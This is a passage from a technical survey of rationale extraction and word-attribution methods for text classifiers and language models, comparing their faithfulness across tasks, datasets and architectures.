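That conclusion is probably right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The full-text network had never seen fragments, so 58% may understate what they contain. Hooker and colleagues found the same problem with damaged images. The new predictor also did badly on reviews outside its training set. An extractor that ignores the label has no systematic way to encode it, so the predictor most likely memorised chance patterns in the training reviews. The experiment does show how readily a predictor will use meaningless fragments, and a cooperative extractor could build on that.

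Their remedy is an attacker, a network that selects words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to associate full stops with praise, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The predictor is then trained to treat every label as equally likely when given the attacker's selections. The attacker succeeded very often on ordinary models, but only about half the time after this training. The second result adds little evidence because it is close to what the predictor was directly trained to produce. A successful attack also doesn't always reveal a meaningless pattern, since a mixed review contains both positive and negative opinions.

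Agreement with human rationales improved in all nine beer settings. The largest gain was on appearance with about 10% of the text selected, where F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 and accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%. Jacovi and Goldberg would reject human rationales as a test of faithfulness, but Liu and colleagues want the rationale to show what connects texts with labels in the data, whichever model makes the prediction. Human rationales are a reasonable standard for that purpose. If a model learned the wrong connection, though, a rationale faithful to that model would have to be different.

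Much the same group has also questioned the training objective itself. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, start from the criterion behind most of these models, which is to choose the rationale that shares the most information with the label:

I(label; rationale) = H(label) − H(label | rationale)

H measures uncertainty, so the criterion favours words that leave the least uncertainty about the label. In practice, training does this by minimising the predictor's loss. Once the selected words are enough to predict the label, adding more reduces the loss very little. In "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough for a positive label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.50 with neither half, 0.97 with one and 0.99 with both. The loss, −log of that probability, falls from 0.69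 to 0.03 when the extractor selects one half, and only to 0.01 when it adds the other. A small length penalty is then enough to make the shorter rationale score better. Redundant evidence therefore causes problems in training extractors, as it did in deletion tests.

Liu and colleagues confirmed the pattern by replacing parts of human rationales with other words from the same review. Once about 60% of the true rationale was in place, adding the rest barely reduced the loss. By contrast, the length of the vector that the predictor's encoder computed from the words grew faster as the rationale neared completion. Trained networks tend to produce longer vectors for the kinds of input they have learned to use than for unfamiliar input. They therefore train the extractor to maximise that length, and use the label's loss to train only the predictor.

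On beer appearance, F1 agreement with human rationales rose from 66.5 to 72.7, and to 75.2 with the two objectives combined. The gain on reviews of hotel service was smaller, from 46.8 to 48.6. The extractor is no longer rewarded directly for helping the predictor reach the right label, which might also discourage codes. But the predictor's encoder still learns from whatever the extractor selects, so a meaningless pattern it had learned to use could also produce a long vector. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

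### What each task still has to train

Most of these models must be trained from scratch for each task. Lei and colleagues trained a separate extractor and predictor for each of appearance, smell and palate, although the reviews described the same beers. An extractor that finds remarks about smell is no use for predicting a rating of appearance, and the predictor paired with it has learned only from the words it selected.

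FRESH can use a fixed rule, "keep the highest-scoring words", instead of a trained extractor. Jain and colleagues found that training an extractor to imitate the rule didn't improve the results. A trained extractor was useful only for also learning from human rationales, which helped slightly on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC. The rule works with any text classifier that can score its input.

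The settings used with the rule still depend on the task. Jain and colleagues kept between 10% and 30% of the text, based on the length of human rationales where they had them. Attention scores gave better results than gradient scores on SST (0.81 against 0.70) but worse results on MultiRC (0.63 against 0.67).

A rule can select the words, but it can't replace the predictor, which has to learn each task's labels from the words selected for that task. The selected words are faithful by construction only to this predictor's predictions. A company with twenty finished classifiers could use one rule to select words for all of them, but it would have to train twenty new predictors and use their predictions in place of the classifiers'.

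## Extracting rationales without training an extractor

Training-free procedures let a company with twenty finished classifiers explain them, which it would usually prefer to replacing them. These procedures run an existing task model on a text and on altered copies of it, then compute a rationale from the results. Their formulas are not specific to any task, so the same code can explain a sentiment classifier or a fact checker.

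### Four ways to score words

Many of these procedures begin with an attribution method. In the table, p is the probability of the predicted label, xᵢ is the vector for word i, and bᵢ is the vector of a neutral stand-in, such as a mask symbol.

| Method | Score for word i | Runs for a text of n words | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | p(full text) − p(text without word i) | n + 1 | Output probabilities |
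| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂p/∂xᵢ | One forward, one backward | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · average gradient on the path from b to x | Tens to hundreds, forward and backward | Gradients |
| LIME | Word i's coefficient in a linear model of the outputs | Up to thousands | Output probabilities |

Leave-one-out measures the effect of a deletion directly. Gradient times input estimates a similar effect without deleting anything. It multiplies the gradient by the word's vector, which gives the expected drop in the output if the vector shrank to zero and the output kept changing at the same rate. That rate is constant only in a linear model.

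Integrated gradients drop that assumption by measuring the gradient at many points between the neutral text and the real one:

score = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂p(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here the input changes from a neutral text to the real text as α rises from 0 to 1. The scores of all the words then add up to p(x) − p(b), a property called completeness. This method also requires choosing the neutral text. The original proposal for text models used a vector of zeros, but Hase and colleagues used mask symbols because zeros had disturbed their models more.

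LIME, as described earlier, fits a linear model to the outputs for many copies of the text with words removed.

The earlier review, "Tedious and lifeless", shows how the methods differ. The classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.90 if the input contained either word and 0.20 if it contained neither. Suppose that when the words are partly faded, this probability is 0.90 − 0.70(1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the strengths of the two words, from 0 to 1.

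- Leave-one-out gives both words zero, because deleting one changes nothing.
- Gradient times input also gives both words zero. The slope for "tedious" is 0.70(1 − b), which is zero when "lifeless" is at full strength.
- Integrated gradients average that slope as both words fade in together, which gives 0.35 each. The scores add up to 0.70, the whole change.
- LIME, with one copy for each of the four combinations, also gives 0.35 each. The average output is 0.90 with "tedious" and 0.55 without it.

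So the methods that use more compute can give credit to redundant words where those that use less give none. This does not guarantee better results on real models. In the earlier comparisons, integrated gradients sometimes did worse than random scores.

### Choosing the method, length and type for each text

To turn word scores into a rationale, someone has to choose the attribution method, the number of words to keep, and whether to take scattered words or an unbroken span. Researchers normally make these choices once for a whole dataset, which can produce poor rationales for individual texts. For the sentence "It's just incredibly dull", a limit of 20% allows only one word, and attention scores select "incredibly" rather than "dull".

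Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, let the task model's own behaviour settle the choices for each text:

1. Score the words with each of several attribution methods. They used attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input.
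2. From each set of scores, form candidate rationales of every length up to a limit, both as scattered words and as unbroken spans.
3. Mask each candidate in turn, run the model on what remains, and measure how far its output distribution moves from the one for the full text.
4. Keep the candidate that moves it furthest.

A user can also fix some of the choices and leave the rest to the procedure. To save time, Chrysostomou and Aletras tried lengths in steps of 2% of the text. With a limit of 20%, there are ten lengths to try, so six methods and two types of rationale need about 120 masked runs, in addition to computing the scores. For MultiRC passages, choosing the length of a scattered rationale took about half a second, instead of three seconds when they tried every length, and the faithfulness scores barely changed.

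They tested the procedure on four datasets with BERT-type models. The table gives normalised comprehensiveness and then normalised sufficiency, with higher better for both.

| Chosen separately for each text | SST (film reviews) | AGNews (news topics) | Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: best fixed method, scattered words | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.12 |
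| Nothing: best fixed method, unbroken span | 0.46 / 0.71 | 0.17 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.47 / 0.07 |
| Method only, scattered words | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.84 / 0.38 | 0.59 / 0.09 |
| Method, length and type | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.88 / 0.49 | 0.69 / 0.06 |

When the procedure chose only the method, its rationales were significantly more comprehensive than those of all six fixed methods on all four datasets, and significantly more sufficient in 18 of the 24 comparisons. On three of the datasets, the best fixed method still produced more sufficient rationales, but the best method varies from task to task, and a user would have to know in advance which one to use.

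Adding weak methods to the pool usually helped, because even a weak method is occasionally the best one for a particular text. But averaging all the scores into one ranking did worse than the best single method.

Choosing the length as well made rationales shorter. On MultiRC, they averaged 15% of the passage, where the limit was 20%. This mostly raised comprehensiveness for unbroken spans and lowered sufficiency, which is unsurprising because a shorter rationale gives the model less text to base its prediction on.

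### Whether this is circular

The procedure selects rationales by nearly the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures. Chrysostomou and Aletras tried four ways of measuring the change in output, and one of them, the drop in the predicted label's probability, is exactly comprehensiveness before normalisation. Selecting by that measure guarantees that, for every text, the chosen rationale is at least as comprehensive as any other candidate. Their main experiments used a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two output distributions, but the average scores were almost identical. The procedure was therefore almost certain to win on comprehensiveness. The sufficiency results are better evidence because sufficiency was not used to select the rationales.

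The Evidence Inference column shows that selecting rationales by one measure can worsen another. Sufficiency was as high as 0.85 with unbroken spans, but only 0.49 when the procedure could choose between spans and scattered words, presumably because masking scattered words does more damage and the procedure selects only for damage.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, turn the objection into an argument for optimizing the metrics. They ask why researchers who accept comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of a good explanation invent other formulas and then check how well those score. Zhou and Shah instead use beam search, described earlier, to search directly for the ranking with the largest difference between the two metrics.

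On film-review sentences with a RoBERTa model, the search gave a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020 (lower is better for sufficiency). LIME, the best of the ordinary methods, had 0.682 and 0.033. The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence when it kept a hundred partial rankings at each step, compared with 4.8 seconds for LIME. When it kept only one, it took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME. Hase and colleagues had found something similar with a cruder search, in which the best of about a thousand random selections beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

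A search risks finding quirks in the measure or the model, so Zhou and Shah checked for this in three ways. In one check, the search needed to delete the smallest share of words to change the label (25.2%, against 28.1% for LIME), though LIME beat it on two other measures. In another, they added random noise to the rankings. The search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods but stayed ahead on the measures it had led.

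Their third check is the most informative because the search couldn't optimise for it. They gave reviews random labels and then planted clues that matched the labels, so a model could succeed only by using the clues. Depending on the dataset, they added a word such as "terrible" or "excellent", added a whole sentence, or replaced common words, for example changing "a" to "the". They planted the clues in one class or both. The table shows the share of clue words each method ranked at the top.

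| Planted clue | Direct search | LIME | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Added word, one class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Added sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Added sentence, one class | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Replaced words, one class | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Zhou and Shah conclude that these results largely dispel the worry. The results do show that the search isn't producing nonsense. But the search clearly beat LIME on the target measures, and here that lead almost disappears. It wins outright only when a sentence is planted in just one class. In that case, deleting the clue leaves a normal text of the other class, so the test resembles comprehensiveness. Plain gradients had by far the worst scores of any real method on the target measures, yet when sentences were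 planted in both classes, they found slightly more of the clue words than the search did.

Whether the procedure is circular depends on what someone infers from the score. If a rationale is a pair of predictions about what the model will do when words are missing, the natural way to find one is to search for words that make those predictions true, and anyone can confirm the result by running the model again. But the score isn't also evidence that the search is a better method than LIME, because any method can come first on a measure built around it. For example, leave-one-out correlates perfectly with the effects of deleting single words, because those effects are its scores.

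How much a high score means also depends on how the model behaves on incomplete text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, dramatically raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. They exploited the fact that rationales, and texts with the rationale removed, look different from ordinary texts and from each other. This result supports Hase and colleagues' advice to use direct search on mask-trained models.

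### Greedy rationalization

Comprehensiveness rewards large changes in probability. Another approach is to look for the smallest set of words that leads the model to the same output. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, apply this to language models, which need a separate rationale for every word they produce. Finding the smallest set exactly would mean checking an enormous number of combinations, so their algorithm, greedy rationalization, builds one up:

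1. Start with the word just before the one to explain, because most language models can't predict without it.
2. Try adding each of the other words in the context, and keep the one that most raises the probability of the model's output.
3. Stop when that output is the model's top prediction, and otherwise repeat step 2.

Suppose a model has produced "bark" after a sentence about loud and hungry dogs, and the rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "the" gives "bark" a probability of 0.04, "and" 0.03, "hungry" 0.13 and "loud" 0.41, so the algorithm adds "loud". If "bark" is now the top prediction, the rationale is "loud dogs"; otherwise, the search continues.

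The algorithm needs no gradients. Finding a seven-word rationale in a fifty-word context takes about 280 runs, but each run covers only a few words. On GPT-2 Large, the algorithm took 0.3 seconds on average, while an exhaustive search took over a minute even on the easier examples.

Ordinary language models handle such fragments badly. If GPT-2 is given only the word "the" from anywhere but the start of a text, its top prediction for the next word is another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on contexts with random words missing, which took 15 hours on one graphics processor and didn't make the model worse at ordinary prediction. The algorithm trains no extractor but requires changing the task model. It still ran without the fine-tuning, but its rationales averaged 13.1 tokens instead of 7.1 on the test described next.

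That test used passages in which an early word determines the last one, with an irrelevant sentence in between. In one, a traveller lands in Japan, has a terrifying dream about a grandmother, and is staying in the capital, which the model must name. Greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones, compared with 2.6 times for the best alternative, which added words in order of their average attention until the prediction was right. Nearly every method's rationales included the decisive word. Greedy rationales included no words from the irrelevant sentence in 43% of cases, compared with at most 13% for the other methods.

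Comparing lengths favours the greedy method, because it is designed to find short sufficient rationales. Agreement with people is a more independent comparison, although it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. On 107 story passages, greedy rationales averaged 17.9 tokens and had an F1 of 0.35 with the words people needed to guess the ending. Attention rationales averaged 48.7 tokens and had an F1 of 0.28. The attention method was ahead when only the first five tokens were counted, but it then had to add many more words before the model made the right prediction.

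For German-to-English translation, Vafa and colleagues joined unrelated pairs of sentences and counted how often a rationale for one sentence included words from the other. Greedy rationales contained an average of 0.12 such words in each language. The best alternative, ranking words by the size of their gradients, averaged 0.40 in German and 0.44 in English. However, greedy rationales included at least one unrelated German word slightly more often (9% of cases against 6%). On translations where people had marked which words correspond, greedy rationales were about half as long as the others and had the best F1, 0.24 against 0.16. The first German word in them was right 64% of the time, about the same as the best attention method's 66%.

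The stopping rule has a weakness that these results don't show. It only requires the output to be the top prediction, even if the output is less probable than it was with the full context, and it ignores everything left out of the rationale. So for "Tedious and lifeless", it would stop after one word.

### Optimising a mask for each text

Greedy rationalization considers one word at a time. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, adjust all the words together. Their method, MaRC, gives each word a mask value between 0 and 1 and blends its vector with that of a padding symbol, which models learn to ignore in training. A value of 1 keeps the word and 0 replaces it. A second copy of the text uses the opposite values, so it contains whatever the first one leaves out. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to lower this cost:

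cost = −log p(label | kept text) + log p(label | removed text) + α(average mask value)² − β(average log σ)

The first term rewards sufficiency, the second comprehensiveness and the third brevity. The last term encourages unbroken passages. Each word i has a weight wᵢ and a reach σᵢ, and the mask value of word j combines the weights of all the words around it:

mask value of word j = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−(i − j)²/σᵢ))

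The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a reach of 4, a word passes 78% of its weight to its immediate neighbours, 37% to the words two places away, and almost nothing to those four places away. The penalty falls as the reach grows, so neighbouring words tend to be kept or removed together. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that this grouping belongs in a faithful explanation, because "good" counts as praise only if the model's input also shows that no "not" precedes it.

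Their results suggest that smoothness helps plausibility more than faithfulness. With a BERT classifier on film reviews, removing the smoothness term lowered the score for matching human-marked passages from 0.163 to 0.091 but slightly raised comprehensiveness, from 0.518 to 0.535. Removing the second term of the objective cut comprehensiveness to 0.304.

MaRC agreed with human rationales better than the nine other settings and methods in the comparison. Only Shapley value sampling, which adds the words in random orders and averages each word's effect on the output, beat it on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Brinner and Zarrieß observe that Shapley value sampling's calculation closely resembles these two measures. MaRC's objective function also closely resembles them.

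They tested on one text dataset because few others have human rationales marked as passages. MaRC needs gradients and hundreds of runs, which take two to three minutes per text with BERT. It also doesn't determine how long a rationale should be, so to turn mask values into a definite selection, they trained a small regression model to predict how many words to keep.

### What to fix before explaining generated text

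A classifier gives a text one label, whereas a generative model produces a sequence in which each word becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores for a generative model have no definite meaning until someone specifies five things: the output to explain, the numerical score that represents it, what stays fixed, which parts of the text can receive credit, and how the model generates text.

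Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier word can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit and the French words stay fixed, "black" gets the most. Both results are correct answers to different questions. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the prompt hardly mattered because most of the credit went to the model's own words. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary could easily make this mistake and never look in the document for the statement's source.

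To see how much the choices matter, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a language model's short answers to 120 questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit and the question 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When only the prompt could receive credit, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed. Explaining a token's probability and explaining the logarithm of that probability produced rankings of the prompt tokens with a correlation of only 0.47, although the two tasks seem nearly the same.

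Completeness also failed in this model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The model switches subnetworks as the input gradually changes into the full text, and the gradients don't capture the resulting jumps in output. With 200 steps, the scores missed the true change in output by a median of 47%. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced that error to 17%. Yet the model's word rankings still beat random ones in a deletion test for 91% of the output tokens, so a method can violate completeness, its defining equation, and still rank words usefully.

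An explanation of a generated word also needs an alternative to compare it with, because the model could have written thousands of other words. Yin and Neubig showed in 2022 that explaining why a model produced one word instead of a specific alternative gives different and more interpretable attributions than explaining the word alone. In the translation, "black" should explain why the model wrote "noir" instead of "blanc", and "chien", which is masculine, should explain why it wrote "noir" instead of the feminine "noire".

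The input needs alternatives too. Most methods compare a prompt word with a blank. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare it with every token v that could have stood in its place, weighted by how likely each one is given the rest of the prompt:

score = log [ p(response | prompt) / Σᵥ p(v | rest of prompt) × p(response | prompt with v) ]

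Suppose the response "Le chien est noir" has a probability of 0.60. Given the rest of the prompt, "black" has a probability of 0.3 and other colours have a combined probability of 0.7. The response has almost no chance with another colour, so the denominator is 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18 and the score for "black" is log(0.60/0.18) = 1.20. The model could guess "is" with a probability of 0.95, so the denominator for that word is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 and the score is only 0.05.

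This avoids blanks, and the weights come from the model itself. But it gives almost no credit to a word that the rest of the prompt makes obvious, even if the response depends heavily on that word. Computing the sum exactly requires a run for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt, or tens of thousands of runs per word.

Shilpika and colleagues tried it on seven prompts and eight small models. One prompt labelled its parts "Passage" and "Question", and a small Llama model gave a muddled answer. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, which means that other tokens would have made the answer more likely, and the model's probabilities were higher for the ending of "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the answer became coherent. This is a good example of testing an attribution by changing the prompt, though it is only one case.

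A prompt can also affect an answer indirectly, through steps the model writes before the answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, account for that influence with a method called CAGE. CAGE can use any attribution method to score each generated sentence against everything before it. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. Finally, it passes the credit for each intermediate step back to whatever influenced that step.

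For example, suppose a model solves a sum in two sentences. Fact A in the prompt accounts for 0.9 of the influence on the first sentence, and fact B for 0.1. The second sentence gives the answer, and its direct influences are 0.1 from A, 0.3 from B and 0.6 from the first sentence. By direct influence alone, B matters three times as much as A. Adding the indirect influence through the first sentence gives A a total of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and B a total of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

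Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct influence alone, using five attribution methods on Llama and Qwen models. They deleted prompt sentences in order of importance and measured how quickly the original output became unlikely. CAGE did better in every test, by an average of 16% on arithmetic problems. On arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, it also spread credit more evenly over the relevant ones in 17 of 20 comparisons. They replaced deleted sentences with end-of-text markers, which are unusual input, but they did so for both CAGE and direct influence.

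Setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz accept this because negative credit passed along several steps can cancel out or grow without limit. They describe the graph as a simplified way to trace influence, not a direct account of the model's computation. If the model answers in a single sentence, there are no intermediate steps, so CAGE gives the same result as direct attribution.

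## Whether one attribution method is equally faithful on every task

A training-free procedure gives word scores for any classifier, but the scores may be faithful for one classifier and misleading for another. Comparing raw faithfulness scores between tasks is not a reliable way to tell which. Edin and colleagues showed that the best attainable score depends on the model, and each task usually has its own model, so a comprehensiveness of 0.5 on one task and 0.3 on another may be equally good. It is safer to check whether the same methods rank highest on every task and whether they beat random word scores there.

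### Three tasks and three architectures

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues trained BERT, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM (a recurrent network) on three tasks, with five copies of each model. They masked the 10% of words that an attribution method scored highest, then 20%, and so on, and measured the area under the performance curve. Lower is better, because masking the words a model relies on most should hurt its performance early. Each cell gives the results for BERT, the CNN and the LSTM, in that order.

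| Method | Inference | Long film reviews | Tweet sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 38.0 / 34.2 / 38.3 | 49.1 / 49.0 / 36.2 | 39.3 / 35.7 / 37.2 |
| Gradient times input, norm | 37.1 / 31.6 / 38.0 | 50.2 / 49.2 / 36.0 | 37.0 / 35.9 / 36.8 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | 57.0 / 47.1 / 49.5 | 64.5 / 62.1 / 43.6 | 55.5 / 64.5 / 48.7 |
| LIME | 48.1 / 56.2 / 51.9 | 59.0 / 59.1 / 44.4 | 42.2 / 65.8 / 55.0 |
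| Leave-one-out | 55.2 / 54.3 / 54.7 | 69.0 / 59.9 / 45.0 | 52.2 / 61.2 / 48.7 |
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

Both norm methods beat LIME and leave-one-out in all nine combinations, so this ranking holds across tasks and architectures. But on long film reviews, with BERT or the CNN, the best methods only match random scores. A user who picked the top method would have picked correctly and still received rankings no better than noise. (The LSTM's lower numbers there are probably no sign of better explanations. Its F1 was only 0.57, against 0.86 for BERT, so it had less performance to lose.)

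How the gradient was reduced to a single score per word, a small choice in the calculation, mattered as much as the task. The gradient has many components for each word, which can be combined by taking the vector's norm (its length) or by averaging. Averaging lets positive and negative components cancel, and it made gradient times input slightly worse than random for BERT on the inference task.

The ranking also doesn't hold in other studies. On the mask-trained RoBERTa described earlier, signed leave-one-out scored far better than the gradient norm on film-review sentences. Both studies included sentiment, so the task alone can't explain the reversal. The models were trained differently, and the later test was recursive and favoured signed methods.

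### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used a test that doesn't depend on how a model reacts to masks. They planted a clue that the model had to use:

1. Choose a type of shortcut. In the simplest, one special token gives the label. In the second type, that token counts only if another special token is present. In the third, two tokens appear and whichever comes first gives the label.
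2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut at random positions and set the label to match. Adding the copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Give both models a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. The first should be almost perfect and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Count how many of the shortcut tokens each attribution method ranks at the top.

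For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, so that neither token was enough alone. All the shortcut models scored at least 99.7% in step 4, while the others scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average. Zhou and Shah's planted clues, described earlier, came with random labels, whereas here the model still has to learn the real task, so it is closer to what a developer would have.

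The table gives the share of top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut, for four of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Model and method | Film sentences, one token | Film sentences, ordered pair | Long film reviews, token in context | Toxic comments, one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
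| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The largest reversals in how methods perform come from changing the model. The gradient norm is nearly perfect on BERT and often poor on the LSTM, while gradient times input does roughly the opposite. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. The type of shortcut matters too. Gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but only 35% of the tokens when context mattered in long reviews, so testing it only on single tokens would overstate its faithfulness.

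Even for a single method, the best settings can depend on the dataset. For integrated gradients with BERT and single-token shortcuts, a neutral text of padding tokens worked slightly better than one of mask tokens on film sentences (0.79 against 0.71) but far worse on long reviews (0.28 against 0.99).

LIME was the most consistent method. With 3,000 altered copies of each text, its lowest score across all 18 settings was 0.59, while each of the other three methods fell below 0.5 in at least one setting. On this evidence, LIME is the sensible choice for someone who knows nothing about the model, but the gradient norm is better if the model is known to be BERT. However, each model was trained only once, and a made-up token that determines the label by itself is easier to identify than the evidence scattered through an ordinary review.

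### Texts from another domain

A classifier may also receive texts unlike those it was trained on. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained a separate BERT model on each of six review datasets: film sentences, long film reviews, Yelp, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They explained each model's predictions on its own test set and on two of the others, and scored the explanations by normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness (higher is better for both).

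Faithfulness scores often rose on unfamiliar texts, though Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected explanations to become less faithful. When they moved the Yelp model to film sentences, the sufficiency of its best method rose from 0.32 to 0.45, but random scores rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method's lead shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. They call the rise misleading and recommend reporting random scores alongside every result. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), which follows the same set-up, reports higher scores on familiar texts for every dataset except Yelp, so the direction of the change isn't consistent.

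Attention multiplied by its gradient came first on both measures in all 18 combinations of training and test data. The other methods were less reliable. DeepLift beat random scores on film sentences but did worse than random on pantry reviews, even when the model had been trained on them. When a model trained on musical-instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, plain attention and DeepLift both had lower comprehensiveness than random scores.

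This is the best record of any single method in these comparisons, but all six datasets are reviews labelled for sentiment, so it shows that a method can rank first across several domains of one task. In the same researchers' earlier comparison, which covered more kinds of task, the best fixed method varied.

They also tested two select-then-predict models, measuring accuracy because they take the rationales to be faithful by construction. The model of Bastings, Aziz and Titov showed no significant difference from a full-text network in 9 of 12 transfers to unfamiliar data. The same was true of FRESH in 5 of 12, and only with the better word scores. These counts somewhat overstate how well the models transfer, because a comparison of five runs can miss real differences and the full-text network sometimes did poorly too. When trained on long film reviews and tested on Yelp, the full-text network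 had an F1 of only 41.0.

FRESH's results also depended heavily on the direction of the transfer. When attention times its gradient selected the words, a FRESH model trained on film sentences scored 88.1 on Yelp, compared with 87.9 for the full-text model. A FRESH model trained on Yelp scored only 59.3 on film sentences, compared with 86.8 for the full-text model. This was the worst result of the five attribution methods, even though attention times its gradient had the highest sufficiency and comprehensiveness on the same data. Across all the combinations, only 4 of 36 correlations between those two measures and FRESH's accuracy were significant. A method that explains a finished model well may therefore choose words poorly for a new one.

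### Large generative models

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty compared attention and gradients on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top 20% of tokens, deleted the rest, and counted how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random 20%. Chance is 50%. The results for three of the models were:

| Model and method | Film sentences | Long film reviews | Inference | News topics |
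|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, attention | 68.4 | 94.9 | 77.3 | 62.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, gradient | 55.4 | 91.4 | 53.9 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1, attention | 53.2 | 52.5 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1, gradient | 46.0 | 47.4 | 97.2 | 42.2 |
| GPT-2, attention | 60.6 | 44.0 | 64.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-2, gradient | 56.0 | 42.6 | 29.5 | 48.7 |

With Qwen, attention is usable on all four tasks but much better on some than on others. With Llama 3.1, gradients have the highest score in the table on inference and are worse than chance on the other three tasks. Across the seven models, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method are worse than chance. Most of these are gradient rankings that favour function words at the start of a sentence.

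Some of this variation comes from the test. Basu and Chakraborty repeated it, filling the gaps with words from other texts. For a smaller model, Llama 3.2, attention's score on the inference task fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while gradients stayed at about 83%, so attention went from being the better method to the worse one. Across all 28 combinations, changing the test moved attention across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in only 5.

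A difference between datasets can easily look like a difference between tasks. In one comparison of languages, GPT-2's attention scored 15.8% on French reviews and 52.4% on German ones. When Basu and Chakraborty translated the same English film sentences into both languages, the scores were 37.6% and 34.1%, which suggests that most of the original gap came from the datasets.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) similarly reports that attention averaged over a whole network had given effective attributions for some language models but not for others.

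A few newer methods lead in nearly every test reported. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method ranked first on every combination of model and task, often by a wide margin. Its main measures are the soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan found that these can reward a method for the amount of text its scores retain, so the margin may not reflect faithfulness alone. The method also led on a separate score that this criticism doesn't cover. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes a family of gradient methods that led on most combinations of six models and two datasets. The main exception was one Gemma model on translation data, where integrated gradients did best.

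Walker and Ewetz added credit for indirect influence to five attribution methods, and this raised faithfulness in all 40 tests on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average. The change doesn't make the five methods equally good, but it shows that an improvement need not be specific to one task.

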